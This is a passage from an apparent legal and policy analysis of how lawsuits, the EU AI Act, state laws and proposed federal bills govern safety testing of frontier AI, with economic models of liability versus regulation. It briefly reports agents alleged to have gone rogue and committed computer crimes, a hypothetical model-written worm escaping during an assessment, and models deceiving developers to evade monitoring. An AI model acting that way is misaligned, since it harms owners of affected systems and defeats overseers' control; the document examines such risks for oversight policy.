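OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Its answer to the complaint attributes his injuries at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of the product (quoted in TechSpot). OpenAI's terms of service prohibited users from seeking advice about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2025).

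OpenAI's argument about misuse looks weak, because a manufacturer must generally take account of misuse it can foresee. OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should treat suicidal users, so it expected to have such users. Causation is a more serious obstacle for the family. A jury would have to decide whether a better-tested model would have changed the outcome for someone who had received many referrals to help.

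In lawsuits over ChatGPT users' attacks on other people, OpenAI has focused on whether it owed a legal duty. After a gunman opened fire at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plan and owed no one a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow whose husband died in the attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Cross (2026) reports in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, has sued separately.

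OpenAI makes a similar argument about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. Victims, their relatives and the province have sued. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

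*OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, recounts a *Wall Street Journal* report that in June 2025, months before the shooting, OpenAI flagged and banned Van Rootselaar's account because she had described gun violence, and that its employees discussed calling the police but decided against it. The plaintiffs also claim that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content, in effect alleging that OpenAI made its product less safe after release. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version, that her use then fell by more than 90%, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times over the whole period.

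These motions may depend on how the judges describe the alleged wrong. People generally have no duty to protect others from a third person's crime unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the perpetrator. If the alleged wrong is a failure to call the police, that rule favours OpenAI. If it is releasing a chatbot that helps people plan shootings, the plaintiffs can argue, as Garcia did, that the release itself created the risk. OpenAI's testing is central only under the second description. The Tumbler Ridge motion was still pending in early December. By then, Judge Jacqueline Corley had refused to keep the shooter's conversations sealed, allowing only narrow redactions, so the public will be able to check some of the claims about what ChatGPT wrote.

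### Suits by nine states

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for an injured person to do so. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, also naming Altman as a defendant and alleging that he personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, each in its own courts but with the same lawyers and long identical passages in their complaints.

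The eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. The states say OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. As part of that claim, they allege that OpenAI rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers.

Testing plays a different role in a deception claim than in a negligence claim. In a deception case, the court compares what the company told the public with what it knew or had checked, so an internal evaluation with bad results could be damaging to the company even if the evaluation was thorough. A state usually doesn't have to prove that a particular test would have saved a particular person. But this also means a judge could rule for the states without deciding how much testing OpenAI owed anyone, and a developer that promised less about safety would be harder to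 sue for deception.

Iowa has gone further, with a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states allege that such agents have gone rogue and committed computer crimes, citing OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa's count raises the possibility that a developer could break the law by the way it tests, whereas most plaintiffs complain that OpenAI tested too little.

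### Decisions on evidence

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was being sued for embezzlement. After discovery, a Georgia trial judge granted OpenAI summary judgment on several grounds. One was that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done to prevent the error, while OpenAI's expert gave uncontradicted testimony that the company led the industry in reducing false output. The judge set no standard for testing, but the case shows that a plaintiff needs an expert who can describe one. Without that expert, the developer's comparison with its competitors may go unanswered.

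The closest jury finding comes from a social media case. A woman identified in court as K.G.M. alleged that several companies had designed their platforms to addict young users, and hers was the first such case to go to trial. Snap settled a week before jury selection in Los Angeles and TikTok a few hours before it, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube remained as defendants, according to Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). In March 2026 the jury found both companies negligent.

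The verdict is evidence that jurors will hold a software company to a standard of reasonable care in designing its product, but it is weaker evidence of what they would decide about a chatbot. A jury gives no reasons that later courts could follow, and the jurors in Los Angeles were judging platforms' features, not whether anyone's safety evaluations were adequate. Design is also easier to separate from content on social media, where users write most of the posts and the company decides how to present them. A chatbot's developer trains the system that writes the words, so it has a weaker excuse that someone else wrote them but a stronger argument that a lawsuit over the design is really a lawsuit over speech.

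### Where product liability may not reach

Conway's case involved a consumer app that its maker had released to the public. Frontier developers also do things that fit product liability less well. The Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", and includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. A hosted model is intangible, and the customer never takes possession of it.

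Courts have disagreed about whether comparable services are products. According to Conway's order, a California state judge held in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state found that some alleged defects in social media platforms were analogous to defects in tangible goods. Goldman would not treat anything intangible as a product. Some bills in Congress and state legislatures would define AI systems as products. If a court decides that a model is a service, the plaintiff cannot rely on strict liability or the Restatement's express duty to test before marketing, but can still sue for negligence. This may make only a modest difference in cases about design flaws or missing warnings, because strict liability and negligence claims in those cases both depend largely on which dangers the developer could have foreseen.

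Open-weight models raise a different problem because the developer gives them away, and the person harmed may have used an app that another company built on one. Offering a model for free does not necessarily protect the developer. Character.AI had a free version too, and a company that gives away a model to promote its paid services is still distributing it commercially. A university that publishes a model for research has a better argument that its distribution is not commercial.

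The developer's distance from the final app may matter more. Conway allowed Garcia to sue Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to Character.AI and had supplied the computing services that the app needed. She added that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. An open-weight developer falls between these cases, because it supplies a working model but may never have heard of the company that uses it. It could also argue that anyone who removed the model's safeguards had turned it into a different product. Goldman, however, worries that every developer that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for what they make, and he thinks developers would respond by keeping their models to themselves.

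Ramakrishnan also counts internal deployment among the limits on product liability's scope. In the earlier example of researchers whose model writes a worm that escapes during an assessment, the developer hasn't sold or released anything. The owners of the infected machines therefore have no defective sale or distribution to sue over and would have to rely on negligence. The Florida rule that Conway applied is broad enough to help them because it covers any activity that creates a foreseeable risk, but she applied it to a public release.

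Even negligence law may leave some of these victims without compensation. Courts often refuse damages for purely financial loss, such as a week's missed sales, when the defendant's carelessness injured nobody and damaged no property. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. In such cases, and when a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, Ramakrishnan would also let the victim's case reach a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would especially help victims of a model that its developer had used only internally, who would otherwise have to prove what was wrong with tests that nobody outside the company had seen.

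## What testing do statutes and agencies require of frontier developers?

By early December 2026, two laws on testing frontier models were in force: the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Similar statutes in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Congress has considered several bills but passed none.

None of the four laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. They differ mainly in who decides what to test. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. The three states require large developers to publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risk. In those states, a developer breaks the law if it skips a test it promised to run, but it can often avoid a violation by promising less.

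### The EU's duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk" on the European market, even if their developers are American or Chinese. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The European Commission can also designate similarly capable models below that threshold.

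The developer of such a model must evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against hackers. "State of the art" leaves room for argument, but a developer can't meet that standard just by publishing a plan.

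In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that spells out these duties. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the act, and other companies must show compliance in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with Article 55.

Signatories must test for four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. Evaluators must draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer reports the results to the Commission's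 AI Office, normally by the day of release.

After release, signatories monitor the model and update their report if its risks change materially. They must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that the model was involved. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights, and ten days for a death.

The Code gives much more detail on how to look for risks than on how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and commits not to proceed with a model that fails them. The AI Office can challenge criteria it considers too lax, but the Code sets no risk limit that every developer must meet.

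Article 55 has applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An injured person would have to sue for compensation under other law, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive.

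### Three states that enforce the developer's own plan

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The statute does not specify any tests or set a minimum for how many the developer runs or how hard its testers try.

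By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them. A developer that used no outsiders could comply by reporting that, unless its framework had promised to use them. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and supported languages, and the statute's civil penalties don't apply to them.

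SB 53 comes close to letting each company set its own standard of care, which Judge Hand refused to let an industry do in *The T.J. Hooper*. The legislature knew this would not be enough. Its findings state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and the statute leaves duties under other laws intact. A jury could therefore still find a developer negligent even if it followed a weak framework exactly.

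The duty to follow a published plan still constrains developers somewhat. Before the statute, the major developers had such frameworks voluntarily, and a company that quietly dropped part of its framework broke no specific law. It must now publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework, though the statute excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. Publication also lets researchers and rivals compare companies' tests, and it gives plaintiffs the kind of evidence the Raines found in the GPT-5 system card.

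California has no inspectors to check whether the tests took place. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but first has to learn of the violation, most likely from an employee. SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

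New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. A bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to model it on California's law, and she signed the rewritten version in March 2026. According to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the amendment repealed the original article, repeated California's wording on due care, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

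New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. It also includes rulemaking authority, so officials may be able to make some duties more specific without a new statute.

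Illinois has gone furthest of the three in checking whether companies keep their promises. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls it the first state AI law to require independent audits. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, including the requirements to report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state's emergency management agency. The requirements to have a framework and undergo an annual audit take effect a year later.

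The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audits will work. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published and any other material the audit reasonably requires, but it may require the auditor to read the material on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

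The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the section on frameworks, including the requirement to follow its own framework. An auditor could therefore object if a company skipped an evaluation it had committed to in its framework, or if the framework didn't discuss risk thresholds. But the section doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are low enough. As in New York, fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek them.

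### Which harms the state laws cover

California and Illinois define catastrophic risk the same way, and the definition excludes almost everything that plaintiffs have sued over so far. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

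Neither statute would therefore have required OpenAI to test how ChatGPT responds to suicidal teenagers over long conversations. California's frontier law is about much larger disasters, though the state has a separate statute on companion chatbots. The EU's rules come closer to requiring this, since the Code of Practice treats a single death as a reportable incident if the model led to it.

The definition also leaves out the criminal in van der Merwe and colleagues' example, who uses a model to write a worm, because the worm causes millions of dollars in damage rather than the required billion. Even a far more destructive worm might not count, because a human directed the attack and the clause on helping people build weapons doesn't mention cyberweapons. A developer doing only what California and Illinois require could focus its tests on autonomous cyberattacks and neglect the help its model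 gives human hackers. Most leading developers do test for such help, either voluntarily or because of the EU's rules.

The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. Developers have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, to California or Illinois only if it results in death or injury. Under a narrow exception, they must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. Otherwise, regulators may not hear about near misses, from which they could learn a good deal about what to test.

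### One release under four laws

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $10 billion trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has signed the EU's Code and plans to release the model in Europe and the United States in March 2028, when all four laws should be fully in force. If it released the model in December 2026 instead, only the European and Californian duties would apply.

| Law | By the time of release | Who checks | After release | Highest fine |
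|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | State-of-the-art evaluations, adversarial testing, usually some outside testing, and a report to the AI Office | The AI Office | Monitoring, and incident reports within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Any tests in the company's own framework, and a public summary of results | The attorney general, without routine inspection | Incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
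| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | A state oversight office and the attorney general | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | An annual independent auditor and the attorney general | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

If a company promises six evaluations for dangerous capabilities in its framework but runs only five to meet its launch date, it breaks the law in all three states, even if it publishes an accurate summary and the sixth test would have added little. Illinois's auditor should notice the omission. In Europe, the company is in breach only if the sixth test was part of state-of-the-art evaluation or of the plan it gave the AI Office.

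Now suppose the framework promised only five tests and the company ran them all. The model and the testing are the same as before, but the company has probably complied with the state laws. Illinois's auditor would have no grounds to object. The AI Office could still object if a competent evaluator would have run the sixth test. A court hearing a negligence suit could also consider whether a competent evaluator would have run that test, but only after the model had hurt someone.

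The fines also differ in size. A fine of three per cent of the company's turnover would be $300 million, whereas a single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, or about 53 minutes of revenue. A state could allege several violations, and a lawsuit would damage the company's reputation, but the fine alone gives the company little reason to delay a launch.

Two months later the company updates the model. In California and Illinois it must publish a new summary if the update is a substantial modification, and the company's own framework explains how it decides which updates are substantial. Developers therefore have a good deal of control over when they must report on their testing again.

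### Federal reviews are voluntary

The company in this example would have no obligation to the federal government before release, because the June 2026 executive order's reviews of models with advanced hacking abilities are voluntary. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) quotes the order's aim of rapidly deploying "the best and most secure technology". The government's examiners may know things about cyberattacks that no private auditor does, but the reviews are least likely to catch careless developers, since they are the least likely to volunteer.

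### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most detailed proposal for compulsory federal duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It developed from a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which also covered AI literacy and the workforce (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

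The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier have its duties and those of all the tiers below it. The revenue and spending figures cover three years.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties that the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model and its risk assessments, and incident reports within 72 hours |
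| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework, an annual independent audit, registration, and regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

Because the bill counts expenditure, it covers companies that spend heavily on training but don't yet sell much, which the states' revenue threshold would miss. It also fills some gaps in the state laws by counting help with cyberweapons as a catastrophic risk and requiring developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. However, officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, as Ball warns when discussing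 reasoning models, Congress would have to amend the act to cover those models.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Depending on how specific those requirements were, the bill could move from enforcing a company's own framework towards prescribing its contents.

As in Illinois, an auditor checks each year whether a large developer followed its framework. The verification organisation has the harder job of deciding whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. To get a licence, it would have to submit a plan containing its own benchmarks and methods to the Under Secretary, who must find every part adequate. Congress would not have to write the tests into law, and the organisations could update them as models changed.

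If a verification organisation found a weakness, it would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would address the weakness, and the organisation would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. The company would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report. The organisation would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information undermined an earlier finding. A company that breached these procedures could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

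The bill doesn't expressly require the company to make the recommended repairs, although it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. The organisation also doesn't have to assess each model before release, so a company could receive a good report in January and release a much more capable model in March, before the next regular report is due.

If a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting its development, release or internal use. A verification organisation that found such a risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings.

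A developer could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Courts could suspend a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Anyone who violated an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to prison. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

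### Benefits against catastrophic risk

The verification organisations would judge safeguards by whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the benchmark for their assessments. The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Like Hand's formula, this test multiplies the chance of harm by its gravity and compares the result with something of value, here the model's anticipated benefits.

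But they compare different things. Hand's formula applies to one precaution at a time, whereas the bill's benchmark applies to the whole model. If V is the model's expected benefit, p the chance of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do, the model passes when

V > p × H

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. Its expected harm is $1 billion, well below its expected benefits. A $10 million safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would prevent $500 million of expected harm, fifty times its cost. Omitting the safeguard would be negligent under Hand's formula, even though the model passes the bill's benchmark without it.

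The same is true of a test that costs $10 million and would probably lead the company to install that safeguard. The more useful a model is, the less testing the benchmark requires, which seems backwards for the most capable models. The Under Secretary could correct this by making cost-effective tests and safeguards a minimum requirement for frameworks, regardless of the model's total benefits. Lawmakers could also rewrite the definition to require any safeguard whose benefits exceed its cost.

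Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill lets AI companies decide whether releasing a high-risk model is worth it, although they have a strong incentive to release. Verification organisations would also apply the benchmark, so the largest developers would not be the only judges of their own models. But his objection still holds at release, when the company decides unless the Secretary intervenes. He also says that the market for verification will take years to set up, while the bill would override some state laws immediately.

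### Where the federal proposals stand

The FRONTIER Act has a published text but has made little progress. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only its introduction and its referral to two House committees. In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee to debate and amend it the following month. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models. Such rules would concern the safety of the tests themselves. Trahan proposed revisions to the bill on 19 November. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is still an outline rather than a bill.

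Senators have discussed going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

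This combination would put an open standard like that of negligence law into a federal statute and let officials act on it before anyone was hurt. Much would depend on who had to prove what, which the senators had not settled. If the government could block a model only after finding it dangerous, officials would need evidence, and a developer that had done little testing might not have much to give them. If developers had to prove their models safe first, gaps in their testing would count against them, as they do for drug companies. The negotiators also disagreed over who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts. As of mid-September, the senators had published no text, so these terms come from Reuters's sources: two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them.

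Control of Congress changes in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably build on their own party's framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan plan. A new bill may keep the FRONTIER Act's tiers and verification organisations, but its sponsors will have to renegotiate them with a different majority.

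## When does economic theory favour lawsuits, and when rules?

The bills before Congress would add federal rules to a system in which injured people can already sue. Economists have a standard way to judge when such rules are worth adding, much of it from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. His paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits and rules on four points: who knows more about the danger, whether the company that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

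The aim is to minimise the sum of companies' spending on precautions and the harm that accidents still cause. A company should therefore keep adding precautions as long as another dollar spent prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, which is Hand's formula applied to each additional precaution.

### The four comparisons

Lawsuits have the advantage over rules when companies understand a danger better than officials do. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of someone who chops down a tree in the backyard and hits a neighbour's garage. No authority could know much about that tree and that garage, so it makes sense to let the tree's owner decide how careful to be and pay for any damage. Officials who write a rule in advance often have to set one standard for everybody, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

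Frontier developers also know their own models better than officials do, but this favours lawsuits less than it does with trees. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator could study each of them instead of writing one rule for thousands of people it doesn't know. Developers can also misjudge a model they know well. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies most eager to release models are those that wrongly believe their models are safe. The threat of damages does little to restrain a company that expects to cause no harm. Shavell extends the economic model to dangers that officials can see and companies can't, and finds that rules do better if companies badly underestimate the danger. That could be true of weapons risks, on which governments hold secret information, but is less likely to be true of a chatbot's effects on a lonely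 teenager.

The second comparison concerns a company's ability to pay. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award. Shavell mentions hotel fires, collapsing dams and nuclear accidents, all of which can do more damage than the responsible company is worth. A large AI developer can pay for a wrongful death but not for a pandemic. Judges may not even make a company pay what it can afford. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

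Lawsuits also deter less when victims are unlikely to sue. Shavell's examples include cancers that appear years after exposure and harms spread so thinly that no victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. AI harms vary a lot in this respect. The Raines had their son's conversations with ChatGPT, so they knew which product to blame. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to help steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Election interference may leave no one with a physical injury or property damage to sue over.

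Lawsuits cost less to run than regulation because courts need to examine a company's conduct only after it has hurt someone, whereas a regulator also has to check companies that never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, adds that courts should tend to examine conduct in more detail than regulators do, because they look at fewer cases. This is a good reason not to inspect every household, but it matters much less for frontier AI, where supervising a few very large companies costs little compared with the harm at stake.

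Shavell concluded that society was broadly right to leave typical accidents mainly to the courts and to regulate activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. Frontier AI has features of both groups. A chatbot that gives one user dangerous advice is much like a typical accident, with a known victim and a company that can pay. A model that helps someone release a pathogen is more like the dangers that society regulates, such as a dam collapse. The theory therefore favours lawsuits for the first harm and regulation for the second, even when the same model causes both.

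### Why economists often favour using both

Shavell's 1983 model makes the comparison exact. A company spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. The accident would do harm h. Society wants the company to minimise

x + p(x) × h

But the company has assets of only y, and victims sue with probability q. If lawsuits are its only worry, it minimises

x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)

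The two expressions match if victims always sue and the company can always pay. Otherwise the company takes too little care. The regulator, meanwhile, doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets a standard that suits the average company.

In Shavell's numerical example, each company could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best rule, used alone, would make every company spend $86.12 on care. Shavell then varies how much the companies own and how likely victims are to sue.

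| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better choice if used alone | Best required spending if people can also sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Lawsuits | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Lawsuits | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Rules | $86.12 |

In the first two rows, using both lawsuits and a rule is better than using either alone. The rule can be lighter than $86.12 because the more dangerous companies already spend more than it requires, for fear of being sued. In the last row, the threat of a lawsuit is so weak that no company does more than the rule requires. Lawsuits therefore add nothing, and the rule has to be as strict as it would be without them.

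For AI, this suggests fairly light rules on harms that victims can trace and developers can pay for, with lawsuits encouraging developers to do more. For catastrophes, it suggests rules strict enough to work without lawsuits. The state laws on frontier AI don't yet provide such rules, because they let each developer choose its own tests.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion by studying a different problem, uncertainty about how much care a court will demand. A company facing this uncertainty may take too little care or too much. They showed that a minimum safety standard can correct this, and that it should be lower than it would be if nobody could sue. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a paper of the same title, completed the proof by adding a mild assumption. The argument fits AI developers well, because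 no court has yet told them how much testing is enough.

*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* models injuries that money can't fully compensate, such as death. If potential victims can also change their exposure to the danger, negligence law alone is inefficient, and the best policy may again combine lawsuits with rules.

### A company that cannot pay

Suppose that testing a model and fixing the problems found costs $20 million and cuts the chance that the model causes $5 billion of harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $100 million to $50 million, so the testing is worth $50 million to society, more than twice its cost. But the company has only $1.5 billion to pay damages.

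Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Without testing, it expects to lose 2% of $1.5 billion, or $30 million. Testing would cost $20 million and leave an expected loss of 1% of $1.5 billion, for a total of $35 million, so the company skips the testing.

Under a negligence rule, a careful company owes no damages. If the company is sure that a court would demand this testing, it will test, because testing costs $20 million and removes its liability, while skipping the testing means an expected loss of $30 million. The company gains less from testing under strict liability, where testing only halves its expected damages.

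But this result depends on victims winning their cases. If only half of claims succeed, skipping the tests costs the company an expected $15 million, which is less than the $20 million for testing. Testing would have prevented only half of the disasters, so even a court that could identify those disasters perfectly would reject the other half of the claims for lack of causation. If victims had only the statistics, every claim might fail, because a 50% chance that testing would have prevented the disaster isn't "more likely than not".

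| Rule | Expected cost if it tests | Expected cost if it skips | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, company can pay in full | $70 million | $100 million | Tests |
| Strict liability, company has $1.5 billion | $35 million | $30 million | Skips |
| Clear negligence rule, company has $1.5 billion | $20 million | $30 million | Tests |
| Negligence, half of claims succeed | $20 million | $15 million | Skips |

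A larger harm doesn't change the last three choices. If the disaster did $50 billion of damage, testing would be worth $500 million to society, but the company still couldn't lose more than $1.5 billion. A company with more than $2 billion would test even under strict liability. Google could pay for a $5 billion disaster, so the example applies to a smaller developer, or to a large one facing a harm several times its own worth.

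If regulators always caught the omission, a fine slightly above $5 million would be enough to make the company test in both cases where it otherwise skips testing, because skipping saves it only $5 million. Without any threat of lawsuits, the fine would have to exceed $20 million. California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation would be too small with or without the threat of lawsuits.

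Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because of insolvency, and also argues that the choice affects who has influence inside a company. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that good testing may save the company from ruin. They can't make that argument under strict liability, so businesspeople and programmers may have more say over the risks.

One of Ramakrishnan's own examples shows the limits of this advantage. A company with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose between three safety programmes:

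- A basic programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1%.
- An advanced programme costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%.
- A comprehensive programme costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

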